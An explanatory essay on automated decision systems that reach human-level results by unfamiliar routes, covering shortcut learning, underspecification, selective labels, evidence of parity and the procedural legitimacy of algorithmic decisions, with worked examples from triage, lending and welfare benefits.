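# When Society Accepts Machines That Reach the Right Answers the Wrong Way

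## Background: the same results by a different route

Some automated systems do a job at least as well as the people who used to do it, but use methods that no trained person would. A credit scorecard estimates the chance of default by adding up points for items in an applicant's financial record, whereas loan officers used to rely on their own judgment of the applicant. Image-reading software in radiology flags suspected disease from patterns of pixels, which may or may not be the signs that radiologists learn to look for. Chess engines beat every human player by examining millions of positions before a move. Autopilots hold an aircraft on course by making constant small corrections based on engineers' equations, not a pilot's feel for the aircraft. Institutions have accepted some of these systems on their results alone, and in other cases have asked for more than good results.

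People may want a human decision-maker or a right of appeal only because these catch mistakes, in which case a good enough machine would make them unnecessary. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested this idea on 1,919 job seekers in the United States. Each respondent made eight choices between two imaginary hiring systems. The systems varied independently in how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), who made the decision, and what an applicant could do about it. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised the probability that a respondent chose a system by 28.5 percentage points. Involving a human in the decision raised it by 27.2 points, a statistically indistinguishable effect. A right of appeal raised it by 15.6 points. If appeals mattered only for fixing mistakes, this effect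 should have been larger when the system erred often, but it was about the same when the system erred rarely.

The experiment measured stated preferences about hypothetical systems. Even the most accurate system wrongly rejected one in ten qualified applicants, so an appeal could still correct many errors. The results therefore don't prove that people value procedure for its own sake, though they fit poorly with the idea that people care only about accuracy.

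### Results, mechanism and legitimacy

An outcome metric is a number that scores only results, such as a loan default rate, the number of cancers detected, or crashes per mile. A machine reaches outcome parity when it scores at least as well on a stated outcome metric as the humans it is compared with. The metric must be stated because software can find as many cancers as radiologists do and still send more healthy people for biopsies. A system's mechanism is what it actually uses and does to get from its inputs to its answer. Process legitimacy is the standing a decision has because of how someone reached it, regardless of whether it was correct. A conviction based on forged evidence lacks that standing even if the defendant is guilty.

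Writers use "legitimacy" both for a perception and for a moral judgement. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, treat it as a perception, which a survey can measure. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, ask the moral question of whether an institution is justified in using an automated method for a given decision at all. A system can be seen as legitimate without being so, because the public may accept a system that it would reject if it knew more. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) distinguishes legitimacy, which concerns whether a system should have power over people, from fairness, which concerns how it should exercise that power. A hospital program that erred equally often for men and women would pass one test of fairness, but the hospital might still not have been justified in installing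 it.

### Fitting a program to outcomes

Suppose a hospital wants a triage program to help its emergency department decide whom to treat first. In an older style of automation, senior doctors would write rules (patients with chest pain and low blood pressure go first) and a programmer would turn them into code. This hospital instead fits its program to patient outcomes.

Training starts with examples whose results are known, say 200,000 past visits, each with the patient's admission form, first blood tests, and a record of whether the patient needed intensive care within a day. The program is a formula that turns the form and the blood tests into a risk between 0 and 1. The formula contains adjustable numbers, perhaps millions if it is a neural network. These numbers start at more or less random values, so the first predictions are useless.

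The hospital also needs a measure of error, and a simple one is the square of the gap between prediction and result. If the program gives a risk of 0.2 to a patient who did go to intensive care (a result of 1), the error is 0.8 squared, or 0.64. If it gives 0.3 to a patient who went home (a result of 0), the error is 0.09, and the average of the two is 0.365. The computer then works out whether slightly raising or lowering each adjustable number would reduce the average, and changes them all slightly in those directions. Suppose that after some rounds the first prediction has risen to 0.4 and the second has not moved. The errors are now 0.36 and 0.09, and the average has fallen to 0.225. Many thousands of rounds over all the visits can produce a very accurate program. The hospital then tests the program on visits it left out of the fitting, to check that the program has not just memorised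 its examples.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write the core of this in one line. From a class of candidate predictors, fitting looks for an f that comes close to minimising

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

where X is the input, Y the known result, ℓ the measure of error, and E the average over the population that the examples came from. The route from X to f(X) appears nowhere in the expression. Two predictors with the same outputs get the same score however differently they arrive at them. The engineers do constrain the route somewhat, by choosing which inputs to supply and what kind of formula to fit, but inside those limits only the error counts.

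Many predictors often come close to the minimum. D'Amour and colleagues call a procedure underspecified when this happens, and the predictor the hospital gets may then depend on arbitrary details such as the random starting values. They repeatedly trained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only such details. The models did equally well on held-back data but diverged from one another in stress tests that changed the conditions. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) observe in *Predicting is not Understanding* that accuracy on a dataset rarely captures how well a model matches an expert's understanding of the task.

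*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two small neural networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so the picture shows its output for every possible input, and the researchers could also draw what each internal unit computes. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by picking the ones they liked. The other was trained in the standard way to reproduce the finished picture. Single components of the bred network tended to handle whole features of the image, while the trained network split the same work among redundant fragments that interfered with each other. Changing the trained network's internal settings was also a much poorer way to get sensible variations on the skull. A follow-up, *Unified Factored Representations Resist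 Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), argues that most present training methods are likely to produce the disorderly kind of network, because tidy organisation is rare among all the ways of solving a given problem. The skull networks show that identical results can come from very different workings, but it is still a hypothesis that large models are organised like the trained one.

### Three senses of "the wrong way"

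Suppose the triage program reaches outcome parity. On the held-back visits, it identifies the patients who will need intensive care as often as the senior nurses do, with no more false alarms. The hospital's analysts then find that it relies on a code in the corner of the form that shows which ward printed it, the patient's ethnicity, and a combination of two blood results, each in the normal range, that no doctor has ever taken for a warning. Someone could call relying on any of these the wrong way to decide, but the objection would be different for each.

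The ward code works in the test data but fails when conditions change. Staff rush the sickest arrivals to the resuscitation ward, which prints their forms, so the code is correlated with bad outcomes throughout the hospital's records. The held-back visits used for testing come from the same records and contain the same link. If the hospital later moves all its printing to the front desk, the link disappears, and the program underestimates the risk to the patients who most need help. Its earlier success also depended partly on the staff's own judgement, which the code recorded.

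Researchers call a clue like this a shortcut, meaning a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but isn't what the task is about. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, traced many of the failures of deep learning to rules that use shortcuts to do well on standard tests but fail on harder ones. Medical imaging has many examples. *RoentMod*, a paper on chest X-ray software, describes models that rely on markers that differ between intensive care and outpatient clinics, which is essentially the same clue as the ward code. One example in *SHORTKIT-ML* is software that identified collapsed lungs from the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat them.

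Researchers at Dartmouth Health went further and trained models to tell from knee X-rays who avoids beer or refried beans, which should be impossible. The models reached an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, according to figures from the study quoted in Medical Independent (2025). AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random person with the trait above a random person without it, so 0.5 is guesswork. Neither score is impressive, but knees don't show whether someone avoids beer or beans, so the models must have used other information, such as differences in X-ray equipment.

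A method can work for years on an unreliable basis. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a track coach who picks runners by the colour of their sneakers. The only supplier sells small sizes in red and large sizes in blue, and runners with bigger feet happen to be faster, so the coach gets a fast team every season. The method works until the supplier changes its colours, and the coach may have no way of knowing that the results depended on the supplier.

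Ethnicity is different because this hospital's rules forbid using it in the decision, even though it may predict well. If patients from one group live further away and arrive sicker, for example, the link is real and may hold in other hospitals too, so ignoring it may make predictions less accurate. The objection to using it remains, because people cannot change their ethnicity and so can do nothing to change a decision that depends on it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan show that similar reasoning applies well beyond race. Many US states limit how far car insurers may count events such as the death of a spouse or child, which can lead to money troubles and so predict claims, but which the customer did not cause. Whether a basis is forbidden also depends on the decision. A doctor may properly ask about ancestry when choosing which inherited diseases to test for, but not when deciding who waits.

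Deleting the ethnicity field from the form would not necessarily stop the program from using ethnicity, because other inputs can stand in for it. Chest X-ray models can estimate a patient's age, sex and body size from the image alone, according to *RoentMod*.

The public seems to object to algorithmic decisions based on arbitrary or morally dubious factors, whatever the result. Martin and Waldman ran nine surveys in which people rated the legitimacy of algorithmic decisions by companies. Good outcomes raised the ratings, and an appeal process reduced the effect of bad ones. Neither could make up for using the person's race or the day of the week to make the decision.

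The remaining basis, the blood results, is sound but unfamiliar, because a human expert would not reason that way. Medicine now has a close counterpart. In *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from one Swedish region, using death certificates as the known results. They tested it on patients whose data they had locked away until the journal provisionally accepted the paper. The network identified 2.2% of the sample as high-risk, and this group died suddenly of cardiac causes at a rate of 7.0% a year. The rate was 4.6% among patients with a poor result on the standard test, an ultrasound measure of how much blood the heart pumps with each beat. That test had not flagged 86.1% of the network's high-risk group.

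Nobody could yet say what the network was using, so the team built a second model that altered a low-risk patient's recording step by step until the first model rated it high-risk. Most of the changes were familiar to cardiologists, but a slight slurring late in the heartbeat's main spike was new. It appeared in a single lead, one of the recording's twelve views of the heart. On its own, the slurring predicted sudden death in the Swedish data and dangerous heart rhythms in American data. In a much smaller Taiwanese sample, the effect was similar in size but not statistically significant. From preliminary evidence, the researchers suspect that diffuse scarring of the heart muscle causes the slurring. Sumeet Chugh, a cardiac arrest specialist outside the team, said in Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology* that much more research is needed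 before doctors use the finding to choose patients for implanted defibrillators. No randomised trial has yet shown that acting on it saves lives.

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call a model inscrutable when people cannot follow its workings, and nonintuitive when they can follow them but the relationship it relies on makes no sense to them. The heart model was inscrutable at first. Once the second model let cardiologists see the slurred wave, that part of the heart model was only nonintuitive. Selbst and Barocas argue that intuition is a poor way to judge whether a model's basis is acceptable, since people value machine learning largely for finding relationships that defy intuition. They would rather ask how the developers came to build the model as they did.

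The triage program supports them. "No doctor would reason like that" is as true of the ward code as of the blood results, so the objection can't distinguish a mistake from a discovery. Testing the program in other hospitals does, because the ward code stops working there while the blood results still predict, much as the heart model did when its developers took it unchanged to San Diego and Taipei. Ethnicity might predict just as well in the second hospital as in the first, but the program still shouldn't be allowed to use it in either.

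## What equal results show and what they leave open

Before the hospital can say that the triage program matches the senior nurses, it must choose the metric, the people in the comparison, the population of cases, and the source of the true answers. A different choice on any of these can turn equal results into a clear win or a clear loss for the program.

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is often a poor metric. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) give an example in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on software that predicts reoffending. If fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a program that never predicts a new offence is right more than 95% of the time. It could match most judges on accuracy and still be useless to a court.

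The nurses in the comparison could be the department's best, or whoever is on duty at four in the morning. The cases could come from last year's visits or from next winter's, when more patients have flu. Deciding the true answers also takes care, because the hospital's records show who went to intensive care, which isn't quite the same as who needed it. A patient who needed a bed when none was free looks in the records like someone who didn't need one. If the program flagged that patient, the test counts a correct warning as a false alarm.

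### Experts against formulas

Researchers were comparing experts with formulas long before machine learning. The earliest comparison Grove and Meehl knew of when they wrote *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) was a 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois parolees by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. He counted how many of 21 facts about each offender, such as age and previous offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They did slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. Whether the count did as well as the psychiatrists therefore depends on which prediction matters more.

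In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with a formula that used only a student's aptitude test score and high school grades. The counsellors had both, along with personality tests, a long questionnaire and an interview. They predicted women's first-year grades about as well as the formula did, and men's less well.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered about 20 such studies in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one, and that exception later turned out to rest on inflated statistics. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reached the same conclusion from nearly 100 comparisons in the journal *Science* in 1989.

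*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. In an earlier summary of the project, Grove and Meehl counted a study as a win only if the gap was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, formulas won 64 studies, experts won 8, and 64 were ties. The eight wins for experts had nothing obvious in common. In most studies the experts had all the formula's information and more, and they never had less. The experts' level of experience made little difference to how they compared with the formulas.

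These results are strong evidence that a decision-maker can predict as well as an expert without using expert reasoning. The ties also show that equal accuracy reveals little about how predictions are made. Sarbin's counsellors interviewed each student and formed an impression, while his formula combined two numbers, yet the two methods were about equally accurate for women. Anyone could read that formula and see what it used, but people may have only a neural network's score to judge it by.

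### High scores without the rules

Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, tested whether a high score shows that a network has learned the rules behind its training examples. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented a welfare benefit for pensioners visiting a spouse in hospital, so that he would know the right rules in advance. A claimant had to meet six conditions:

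- be at least 60 if a woman, or 65 if a man
- have paid contributions in four of the last five years
- be the patient's spouse
- not be absent from the UK
- have no more than £3,000 in capital
- live within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient was staying there, or further away if the patient was an out-patient

He generated 2,400 claims, each with the 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant ones. Half the claims met every condition. The rest fell into six equal groups, each designed to fail a different condition, with the other facts filled in at random. He then trained three neural networks, with one, two and three hidden layers (the layers of units between input and output). On 2,000 new claims they scored 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75%.

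Bench-Capon next gave the networks claims in which the claimant's age varied from 0 to 100 and every other condition was met. The networks with one and two hidden layers ignored age and sex, and would have paid the benefit to a child. The third network used age, but it accepted people who were far too young and set the qualifying ages for men and women 15 years apart instead of five. It also had the lowest score of the three. None of the networks had learned the distance condition.

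The scores are high because even a network that applies only four of the six conditions gets about 99% of claims right. Of the 1,200 claims that should fail, 200 are designed to fail each condition. The network rejects the 800 designed to fail the four conditions it applies. The other 400 are designed to fail on age or distance, but each also has a roughly even chance of failing any given one of the other four conditions. The network therefore wrongly accepts only about 400 × (1/2)⁴ = 25 claims out of 2,400.

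When Bench-Capon tested the networks on claims that failed on only one condition, their scores fell to between 72% and 77%. He then trained new networks on such claims.

| Hidden layers | First training: ordinary test | First training: single-failure test | Second training: ordinary test | Second training: single-failure test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.25% | 72.25% | 99.25% | 97.91% |
| Two | 98.90% | 76.67% | 99.00% | 98.08% |
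| Three | 98.75% | 74.33% | Training failed | Training failed |

Both versions of the one-layer network scored 99.25% on the ordinary test, although the second had learned much more of the law. It now applied the correct five-year gap between the qualifying ages for men and women, but still let both qualify about 15 years too early.

The size of the effect depends on how the invented claims failed. Bench-Capon notes that people with no chance of getting a benefit rarely apply, so real refusals may look more like his second set of claims, which would make an ordinary test more revealing. But he could tell the two sets apart only because he had written the rules, and an office that fits a network to old decisions because nobody can state the rules can't make the same check.

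Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2022), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, turned his check into a general method. For each condition, they built a separate test from claims that met all the other conditions, so that only that one decided the result. On their test for age and sex, a network that assumed everyone was old enough would score 42.5%, however well it did on ordinary claims. They repeated the 1993 experiment with modern software and up to 50,000 training claims, in case the original networks had seen too few examples. They also extended the experiment to the Dutch law on compensation for wrongful acts. With their tests, they could identify which parts of the rules a network had missed, and training examples chosen to fill those gaps improved what it learned. Both steps require someone who already knows the rules. Earlier attempts to recover all six welfare conditions with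 other learning methods had also failed.

### Equal scores that come apart in use

Underspecification doesn't require a neural network. D'Amour and colleagues demonstrate it with a standard model of an epidemic, in which the number of infected people, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt = βIS/N − I/D

Here N is the population, S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, β is the rate at which infected people pass it on, and D is the average number of days they stay infectious. At the start almost everyone can catch it, so S/N is close to 1 and the rate is close to (β − 1/D)I. We can therefore estimate β − 1/D from the early case counts, but not β or D separately. Setting β to 0.3 and D to 10 gives a difference of 0.2, and so does setting β to 0.7 and D to 2. Both settings fit the first weeks equally well, but infections peak at about 30% of the population with the first setting and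 at less than 5% with the second. Separate evidence on how long patients stay infectious would help far more than counting early cases more carefully.

The same team trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On ordinary photographs, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. A larger classifier, trained on far more images, was much more accurate on the pixelated photographs, but accuracy still varied several times more between its copies on those than on the ordinary ones.

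Medical software had the same weakness. Ten versions of a program that detects diabetic eye disease varied more in accuracy on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. In another experiment, the researchers trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between their gender-occupation associations and real employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. An organisation that forbids reliance on gender stereotypes could not have used the accuracy scores to choose among them.

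These models date from 2020 or earlier, but the reasoning applies to any system chosen by its score alone. The ward code is a different problem, because a program that ignored it might be less accurate on the hospital's records. When a task is underspecified, a sounder predictor with the same score may already exist, and developers can look for it by testing several versions under changed conditions.

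### When the records mislead

A program can also fit its records perfectly and still be dangerous, if the records measure something other than what its users need to know. The best-known case comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

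The project nevertheless chose logistic regression for use with patients, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). A third system, less accurate than the networks but written as readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective. A program that classified them as low-risk and kept them out of hospital would have denied them the care that was saving them.

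Testing on held-out patients could not expose this error, because those patients had received the same care. Correcting the asthma rule might have lowered the test score. The researchers knew several ways to correct the neural networks for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns they had not found. If pregnant women also received especially aggressive treatment, for example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowered risk.

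Caruana and colleagues later trained a more modern readable model on data from 14,199 of the pneumonia patients. It had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 for logistic regression, so making the model readable did not reduce accuracy on this problem. The model again linked asthma to lower risk, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that those patients also got earlier or more intensive care. Doctors can delete or redraw each of these relationships without retraining the model. In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana described the unrepaired model as a good one for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under their usual care, but doctors deciding on that care need the repaired version.

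Some records have no outcomes for the people who matter most to an evaluation. A court learns whether a defendant will turn up for trial only if a judge grants release, and a lender learns whether an applicant will repay only after making the loan. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this *The Selective Labels Problem*. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it as a graduate student at a company that made very small loans. He could check the software's decisions on applicants it would have rejected but loan officers had approved, but he had no repayment records for applicants it would have approved and the officers had rejected.

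Suppose officers approve 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 48 of the 600 default, a rate of 8%. The software would approve 500 of those 600, of whom 25 defaulted, and 100 applicants whom the officers refused. Its default rate would be about 4% (25 in 600) if all 100 repaid and about 21% (125 in 600) if none did. The records are therefore consistent with a default rate anywhere from about half the officers' rate to more than twice as high.

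Officers may have refused some applicants because of something they noticed in person and never wrote down, so the lender can't safely assume that refused applicants resemble approved ones with the same income and credit history. A randomised trial helps, as D'Amour explains in discussing work by Ben-Michael and colleagues. The lender can give officers the software's advice on a random selection of cases and measure how much it improves their decisions. For software deciding alone, the trial narrows the range of possible results but does not reduce it to a single figure. The lender could learn more by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but hospitals can't ethically withhold intensive care from a random sample of patients with asthma.

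Missing outcomes also affect regulation. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that a figure based only on observed outcomes may overstate a system's accuracy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that comparisons between judges and algorithms give mixed results, partly a consequence of missing outcomes. Experiments let judges and algorithms predict the same cases but leave out much of what a judge sees in court, while studies of real decisions have to estimate what released or detained defendants would have done under the opposite decision.

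### How much a clean record proves

Even with good records, a test may be too small to show parity, especially when failures are rare. Suppose a system has handled n cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

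p ≈ 3/n

If the triage program sends 300 patients to the ordinary waiting room and none of them turns out to need intensive care, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about 3/300, or 1%. A program that failed more often than that would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of having no failures in 300 patients.

A bound of 1% may be too loose to show parity. If the nurses make this mistake once in 1,000 patients, the hospital needs about 3,000 cases without a failure to show that the program is at least as safe. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the hospital would need about 4,700 cases. For aircraft and driverless cars, where failures must be far rarer, the same calculation requires an enormous number of flight hours or miles.

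The bound applies only to cases like those in the test. It is also based only on the failures that somebody notices, so the hospital has to find out what happened to the patients who went home.

### What parity establishes

Suppose the hospital tests the program on a random sample of the patients it will see, knows what happened to every one of them, and has enough cases to rule out a worse error rate than the nurses'. Suppose also that the recorded outcome is the one the hospital cares about, and that using the program won't change what produces that outcome, as it would have for the patients with asthma. Equal results then show that the program would make no more errors of the kind measured than the nurses it was compared with. The hospital can conclude this without knowing how the program reaches its answers, even if the program relies on the ward code, as long as the forms keep coming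 from the same printers.

The conclusion is about average performance, so the program may still do worse than the nurses for a small group of patients and better for others. It is also only about the program working alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a tool may predict better than judges and still not improve their decisions, for instance because the judges routinely ignore its advice.

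## What makes a decision process legitimate

A patient whom the triage program sends to the waiting room may accept that the program makes no more errors than the nurses and still object to how the hospital handled her case. She may want to know why she is waiting, whom she can ask to review the decision, and who decided that a program should do triage. These questions concern process legitimacy, so making the program more accurate would not answer them.

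A legitimate decision process has at least five parts: consistent application of the rules, permitted and relevant grounds, reasons given to the person affected, a way to contest the decision, and an authorised decision-maker who answers for the result. Suppose a state office pays for carers to help disabled people at home, and it turns down a man who doesn't qualify under the state's rules. The decision is correct, but the process behind it could still lack any of the five.

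Consistency means applying the same rules in the same way to everyone. If the office correctly refuses the man but another caseworker approves his neighbour, whose needs are identical, the neighbour's approval is a mistake. The man can still ask why the office held only him to the rules.

The grounds for a decision must bear on its purpose, and the decision-maker must be allowed to use them. If a caseworker refuses an applicant because she dislikes his accent, without opening his file, and the refusal turns out to be correct, she was right by luck. A forbidden basis such as ethnicity is also illegitimate, even though it may predict well.

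When an office gives reasons for refusing an application, the applicant can see what counted against him. If it sends a bare refusal, he can't tell whether to apply again when his health gets worse, or whether the office has mixed him up with someone else. US law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit.

Contestability is the affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. Suppose the office gives the man good reasons but hears no appeals. An appeal would have changed nothing in his case, but nobody could be sure of that without hearing one. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a real system for allocating carers in which an assessor had to record whether a person had any foot problems. The assessor entered "none" because the person was an amputee. A human reviewer would have seen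 at once that this answer was absurd, but the form had no place to explain it.

A legitimate decision must also be made by someone who has the authority to make it and who answers for the result. Suppose the state's rules promise a carer to anyone who can't cook "safely" but don't define the word, and a contractor's programmer picks a definition while writing the software. Her definition may be sensible, and the office may be right to refuse a man who applies, but nobody gave her the power to make public policy. If he complains, the office can blame the software and the contractor can blame the rules. Yao (2026) argues in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* that even if an AI system carried out every task flawlessly once people had set its goals, people would have to settle which goals should govern and who must answer for the outcome.

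A process that lacks one of the five can sometimes make up for it in other ways. English juries give no reasons for their verdicts, but they hear the evidence in open court, and a higher court can overturn a conviction. The stakes also matter. Banks use software to spot stolen credit cards and seldom let customers contest how it works. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan find this unobjectionable because the bank bears most of the cost of a mistake.

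### Two kinds of arbitrary decision

People who complain that a decision was arbitrary may mean either of two things, which Creel and Hellman (2021) help to separate in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*. They may mean that it was inconsistent, because the answer depended on the day or on which official handled the file, or that it had no good basis. A lender that refused everyone whose surname had an even number of letters would be consistent, but its decisions would be arbitrary in the second sense.

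Automation mostly cures inconsistency, because a program applies the same rule every time, but it can also repeat the same mistake every time. Over some twenty years, British prosecutors relied on faulty accounting software to convict hundreds of local post office operators of theft or fraud. Neither putting an existing rule into code nor training a program to imitate past human decisions shows that the rule or the decisions were good.

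Fitting a program to outcomes is a more direct answer to the lack of a good basis, since a fact then counts only to the extent that it helps predict the result. How well this works depends on which result is chosen. Police forces often have to use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, because nobody records every crime. A program fitted to arrest records has a sound basis for predicting where officers will make arrests, but a much weaker one for predicting where people will break the law. The basis can also disappear later. Once the hospital moves its printers, the ward code used by the triage program becomes arbitrary, even though the program hasn't changed.

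Creel and Hellman argue that arbitrariness alone usually wrongs nobody. They worry more about many organisations using the same algorithm, or different algorithms trained on the same data. One employer's foolish rule denies an applicant one job, but a foolish rule in software that most employers use could shut her out of a whole line of work. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan take the stricter view that anyone who makes decisions of great consequence owes the people affected some justification, out of respect for their interests. US law often requires government to have a rational basis for its rules but leaves private companies mostly free to decide badly. The two views differ most over a small firm with an odd rule of its own. Under both views, a program that screens applicants across an industry needs a justification.

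### "Humans are black boxes too"

Defenders of automated decisions often point out that human reasoning is hidden too. A loan officer may not know why one applicant struck him as reliable, and he may be more biased than the program that replaces him. It can seem unfair to demand a level of transparency from machines that people don't provide.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reply that the machine should be compared with the bureaucracy it replaces, not with one person's judgement. Institutions rarely leave hiring, credit or university admissions to one person. They use formal rules and several people with set roles, partly because individuals are subjective and inconsistent. Many bureaucracies also have safeguards to ensure that officials use the right information and that applicants can challenge mistakes. A program that takes over the decision may remove these safeguards.

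The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg argues that institutions require reasons precisely because human minds are inscrutable and prone to error. A caseworker's letter, for example, has to set out grounds that a supervisor or a court can check against the file and the rules, even though nobody expects it to be an accurate record of her thoughts. On this view, the fact that people can't fully explain themselves is an argument for procedural safeguards and no reason to drop them when a machine takes over.

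The reply is convincing for loans and public benefits but weaker for some medical decisions. A triage nurse decides alone, in a minute or two, and a radiologist may read a scan with nobody checking. Their safeguards, such as professional licences, patient records and lawsuits, are looser and less immediate. Bureaucracies also fail by their own standards, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan concede that they can be as capricious as individuals and more dehumanising. The reply also doesn't rule out automation, since an institution could put the same safeguards around a program. The three authors note that organisations resist doing so because it reduces the savings that made automation attractive.

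### Accuracy, equal treatment and transparency

Legitimacy depends on accuracy in one respect: a program that can't predict the outcome at all decides on irrelevant grounds, so its decisions are arbitrary. It is much harder to settle how accurate a program has to be. According to Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, programs that screen reports of child abuse typically have an AUC between 0.7 and 0.8. That is well above guesswork, but it still leaves many families wrongly under suspicion and many children in danger. They don't offer a threshold, and even if the score were higher, a family might still be unable to see the evidence or appeal.

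A decision process can treat groups equally without being legitimate. A lender that tossed a coin for each applicant would approve men and women, and people of every race, at about the same rate, but few people would think this a proper way to decide.

Transparency is easier to mistake for legitimacy, because giving reasons is part of both. But an office could openly publish an unjust rule. It could also explain a decision clearly and leave the person no way to fight it. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, gives the example of someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She knows what the decision depended on, but she can't check the score or find out whether different facts would have changed it. Stewart lists five points at which a challenge can fail:

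- The person doesn't know why the decision went against her.
- She has an explanation but no evidence with which to test it.
- She has evidence but nowhere to take it.
- She can appeal, but the reviewers follow no clear standard.
- She wins, and nobody corrects the decision.

Most accountability rules, Stewart argues, deal only with the first.

Stewart also examined 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025, of which 120 had ended. People with at least some access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109 cases, and people with none won 1 of 11. Stewart doesn't claim that access caused the wins, since strong cases attract the lawyers and regulators who can obtain evidence. The coding probably also widens the gap, because in borderline cases Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is close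 to counting those who already had a good case. People lost all six disputes with online platforms despite having full access to evidence, because a US law, Section 230, shields platforms from liability.

### Whether people feel that a process is fair

Psychologists have mostly studied perceived fairness. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker found that people in a dispute cared about the fairness of both the procedure and the result. The disputants thought a procedure was fairer when they had a say in what the decision-maker heard. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviews the large literature that followed.

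Tom Tyler studied the question outside the laboratory. *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988) draws on his interviews with 652 people in Chicago who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Their view of the procedure strongly affected their satisfaction with the outcome and their opinion of the authorities. People who got what they wanted may also remember the procedure more kindly, so interviews can't cleanly separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of the outcome. Tyler's later *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* divides perceived fairness into the quality of the decision-making (whether people have a voice and the authority is neutral) and the quality of the treatment (whether it shows respect and earns trust).

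*How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?* offers one possible explanation for these findings, which is that people use the fairness of a court's procedure to estimate how likely it is that the court found the truth. The hiring experiment by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt counts against this being the whole explanation, because job seekers valued an appeal about as much when the system made fewer errors.

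### Experiments on automated decisions

Martin and Waldman used surveys to measure how much outcomes, appeals and race affected whether people saw a decision as legitimate. Each survey had between 384 and 538 respondents, recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs. Respondents read 20 to 30 short descriptions of decisions by company software, such as whom to hire or which insurance claims to pay. They rated how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate on a slider from −100 to 100.

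| What the description included | Average rating, good outcome | Average rating, bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 33.2 | −4.1 |
| Outcome and a right of appeal | 35.8 | 17.9 |
| Outcome and use of race | −34.2 | −43.6 |
| Outcome, use of race and a right of appeal | −24.6 | −33.2 |

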